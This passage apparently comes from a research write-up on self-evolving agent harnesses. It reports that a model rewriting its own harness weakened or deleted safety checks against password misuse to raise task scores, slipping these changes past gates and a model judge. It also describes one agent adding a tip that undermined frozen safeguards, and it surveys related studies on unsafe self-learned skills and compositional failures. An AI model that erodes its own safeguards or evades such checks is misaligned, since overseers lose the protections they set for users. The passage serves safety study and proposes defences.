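A larger batch let the gate remove safeguards that had a smaller effect on the number of tasks solved. When a deletion only adds solved tasks, the paired test needs five of them to accept it, because a useless change would win five in a row only about 3% of the time. If the safeguard prevents the agent from solving 15% of tasks, a batch of 20 contains about three that only the new version can solve, which is usually too few. A batch of 40 contains about six. If the safeguard prevents only 3%, a batch of 120 contains about four, so over eight rounds there is a good chance that at least one batch will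 contain five.

The 120-task results are less exact than the others, because So and colleagues drew the tasks from a pool of 60 and many appeared twice. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances. But before running these loops, they predicted where protection would fail for each batch size, and the results matched their predictions.

In the other 18 loops, DeepSeek rewrote the harness freely, usually with instructions to make it cheaper to run. It rarely deleted a whole safeguard and more often weakened one. The gates accepted ten edits to safety text, and seven of them relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points.

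One proposed edit told the agent to check the account after login only if it was unsure whose password it had used. When this check was the only safeguard, misuse occurred in 38% of harmful tasks with the original version and 63% with the rewritten one. An agent that uses the wrong password by mistake may well be sure it is the right one, so the new condition removes the check where it is most useful.

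### The same harness with a different model

A harness that has lost safeguards can look safe until something else changes, such as the model. In one AppWorld loop, the gate rejected any edit that caused new harm in its batch, but it still accepted three deletions that left only the matching rule. The original harness had no misuse under either DeepSeek or the weaker Qwen3-30B. The final harness had misuse in 2.5% of harmful tasks under DeepSeek and 57.5% under Qwen3-30B.

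The first table shows that the matching rule is enough for DeepSeek but does almost nothing for Qwen, which relies mainly on the owner's name. Two safeguards that look interchangeable with one model may therefore differ in effect with another.

Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so a developer would have little reason to use it for them. Still, it misused passwords in only 2 of 200 runs with harnesses that kept the names and at least one other safeguard, compared with 89 of 200 without the names, so its misuse wasn't just random. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which can do the tasks, were much safer. Among harnesses that still looked safe under DeepSeek, those from the more permissive gates led to only 2.5 points more misuse than those from the paired gate. The evidence therefore mostly concerns switches to weaker models, such as when a developer sends simple requests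 to a cheaper one.

More thorough testing for harm helps, but it mainly protects the agent under its current model. The table compares gates in AppWorld, with six loops each. The middle three are greedy gates with an added safety check.

| Gate | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Ordinary tasks solved | Misuse under Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0.33 | 36% | 48% |
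| Rejects new harm in the batch | 1 | 0.83 | 41% | 40% |
| Adds 120 harm tests per version | 0 | 1.17 | 44% | 21% |
| Tests the harness with each safeguard removed | 0 | 1.33 | 37% | 4% |
| Paired | 0 | 1.83 | 39% | 0.4% |

The gate with 120 harm tests kept every agent protected but left five of the six with a margin of 1. It worked much better in a version of OpsSim where each kind of harm had exactly one safeguard. There it rejected all 23 harmful deletions that the greedy rule would have accepted, because no other safeguard masked the damage.

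### GEPA changes the notes and keeps the rules

To see what would happen without planted deletions, So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing program that improves prompts. Its greedy gate keeps a new candidate only if it scores higher than its parent on four tasks. At the end, GEPA returns the remaining candidate with the best score on 27 other tasks. The researchers ran it three times on AppWorld and scored only task success.

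All three final harnesses kept the password rules word for word and caused no harm with DeepSeek. But in two of them, GEPA had rewritten the note format, so that each note included an instruction to log in with the stored password. With Qwen3-30B, these two harnesses led to misuse in two and five of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original harness. The misuse came from only a few tasks, so these results show a risk but can't be used to estimate how often misuse happens.

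A model judge that looked for weakened safeguards missed the problem and marked every safeguard in both harnesses as intact, because the change was outside the text it was checking. It flagged 17 rewrites of the rules during the search, but only two relaxed a check, and 13 had replaced the matching rule with a stricter one. The judge did better in the loops where DeepSeek rewrote the harness. With a veto there, it would have blocked all seven accepted edits that relaxed a check and passed the other three.

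### Two remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to make the safety text read-only. In four loops where DeepSeek could rewrite everything else, the final agents solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the original harness, so the restriction still allowed substantial improvement. The final agents did no harm under DeepSeek and misused passwords in 1.9% of harmful tasks under Qwen3-30B. In OpsSim with three steps, freezing only the ask-first rule kept all six loops protected and lowered task success by about 5 points compared with the greedy gate.

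However, a developer has to know which text to freeze, and an agent can still undermine frozen text by adding instructions elsewhere. One of the four agents added a tip against using steps on extra account checks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness altogether. For example, an account system that refused the wrong password would protect the user whatever the prompt said. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends the same separation for evaluators, logs and permissions.

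The other remedy is to remove each safeguard in turn and test the harness without it. The gate accepts a change only if the agent stays protected every time. This measures the missing margin directly, and in AppWorld it did not lower task success compared with the greedy gate. But it takes 30 harm tests for each safeguard removed. In OpsSim with three steps, the gate protected all six loops by keeping three safeguards, but the agents solved 65% of ordinary tasks instead of 100%. The gate also tests the removal of whole safeguards, not changes to their wording. In all three loops where DeepSeek wrote its own edits under this gate, the matching rule still became weaker.

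### How far these results reach

The study covers two environments, each with one kind of harm. Its forced deletions put far more pressure on safeguards than an ordinary agent would. Some written rules may also matter less than they seem, because capable models often behave safely without them. When the researchers deleted a customer-service benchmark's rule that the agent must ask for confirmation, DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes it made. A gate could not detect that such a rule was useful until someone switched to a model that needed it.

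So and colleagues registered 177 predictions before running the tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part and six could not be scored. Only seven of the 14 tests behind the main claims came out as predicted. Of the other seven, three showed an effect in the expected direction but too small, two showed a larger effect than expected, and two found that a gate that tested for harm protected the agent less well than expected. None of these seven results contradicts the main argument, but the researchers aren't yet good at predicting the size of the effects.

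The chance explanation for AppWorld came only after an earlier prediction, that deletions there would bring real gains, had failed to replicate. The batch-size results in OpsSim are stronger evidence because every prediction for those experiments held.

### Do other studies find the same loss of safety?

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 also find that agents can become less safe as they improve, though few isolate the effect of the gate. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests at first, but only 54.4% after three rounds of writing down lessons from ordinary software tasks, even though no one had deleted a safeguard. The baseline agent had no memory, so any long text about coding in the prompt might have caused part of the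 drop.

The workflow experiment is closer to masked erosion, because it selected workflows by their coding scores. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and chose the best one. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and for a harmful request the most detailed answer was often the most harmful. Adding a safety instruction to that step raised the refusal rate to only 13.1%.

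Agents that train their own weights show a similar decline. Shao and colleagues found this decline in every Absolute Zero model they tested, which fits the rise in attack success after self-play in the ANCHOR experiments. SEAgent, a screen-using agent, completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks before self-training and 55.3% afterward, according to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

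In *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), personal assistants that had modified themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while matched assistants that hadn't changed failed none. However, the researchers had searched for tests that would separate the two groups. Across all the candidate tests in that search, the changed assistants failed 32% and the unchanged ones 24%. This is a fairer comparison, although the search still favoured tests that the changed assistants would fail. In one failure, a tool had hidden private details automatically, but after an update it hid them only when the agent asked it to.

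An agent can also keep an unsafe habit because it worked. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful tasks with harmless ones and let agents save what they learned as reusable skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them did harm in later harmless tasks. The researchers made nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence harmful, so these results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. For one of the agents, checking skills both when it saved them and when it retrieved them cut the rate of later harm from 21.3% to 4.0%.

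Two accepted changes can be safe separately but unsafe together, as can two masked deletions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for this in updates to an agent's memory, instructions, skills and tools. In their example, one update adds Bob to an authorised group and another adds a bank account that the group may use, so together they give Bob access to the account. Among pairs of individually safe updates, 22 of 157 were unsafe together on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another and 19 of 1,243 on a third, so the rate depends heavily on the tasks. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe only when all three were present.

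These studies agree that testing each change once, under current conditions, can miss a loss of safety. They don't establish how common the problem is in deployed agents, which *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as an open question.

Rejecting changes isn't always safe either. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes agents whose edits passed every initial safety test but became unsafe when the rules for authorising actions depended on something new. A gate that then rejected a proposed replacement kept the unsafe version running. Old scores could also make an unsafe version look better than a correct one in the archive. Retesting the current version and the archive under the new conditions, and falling back only on a version that passed, made the agents safer while keeping useful efficiency gains.
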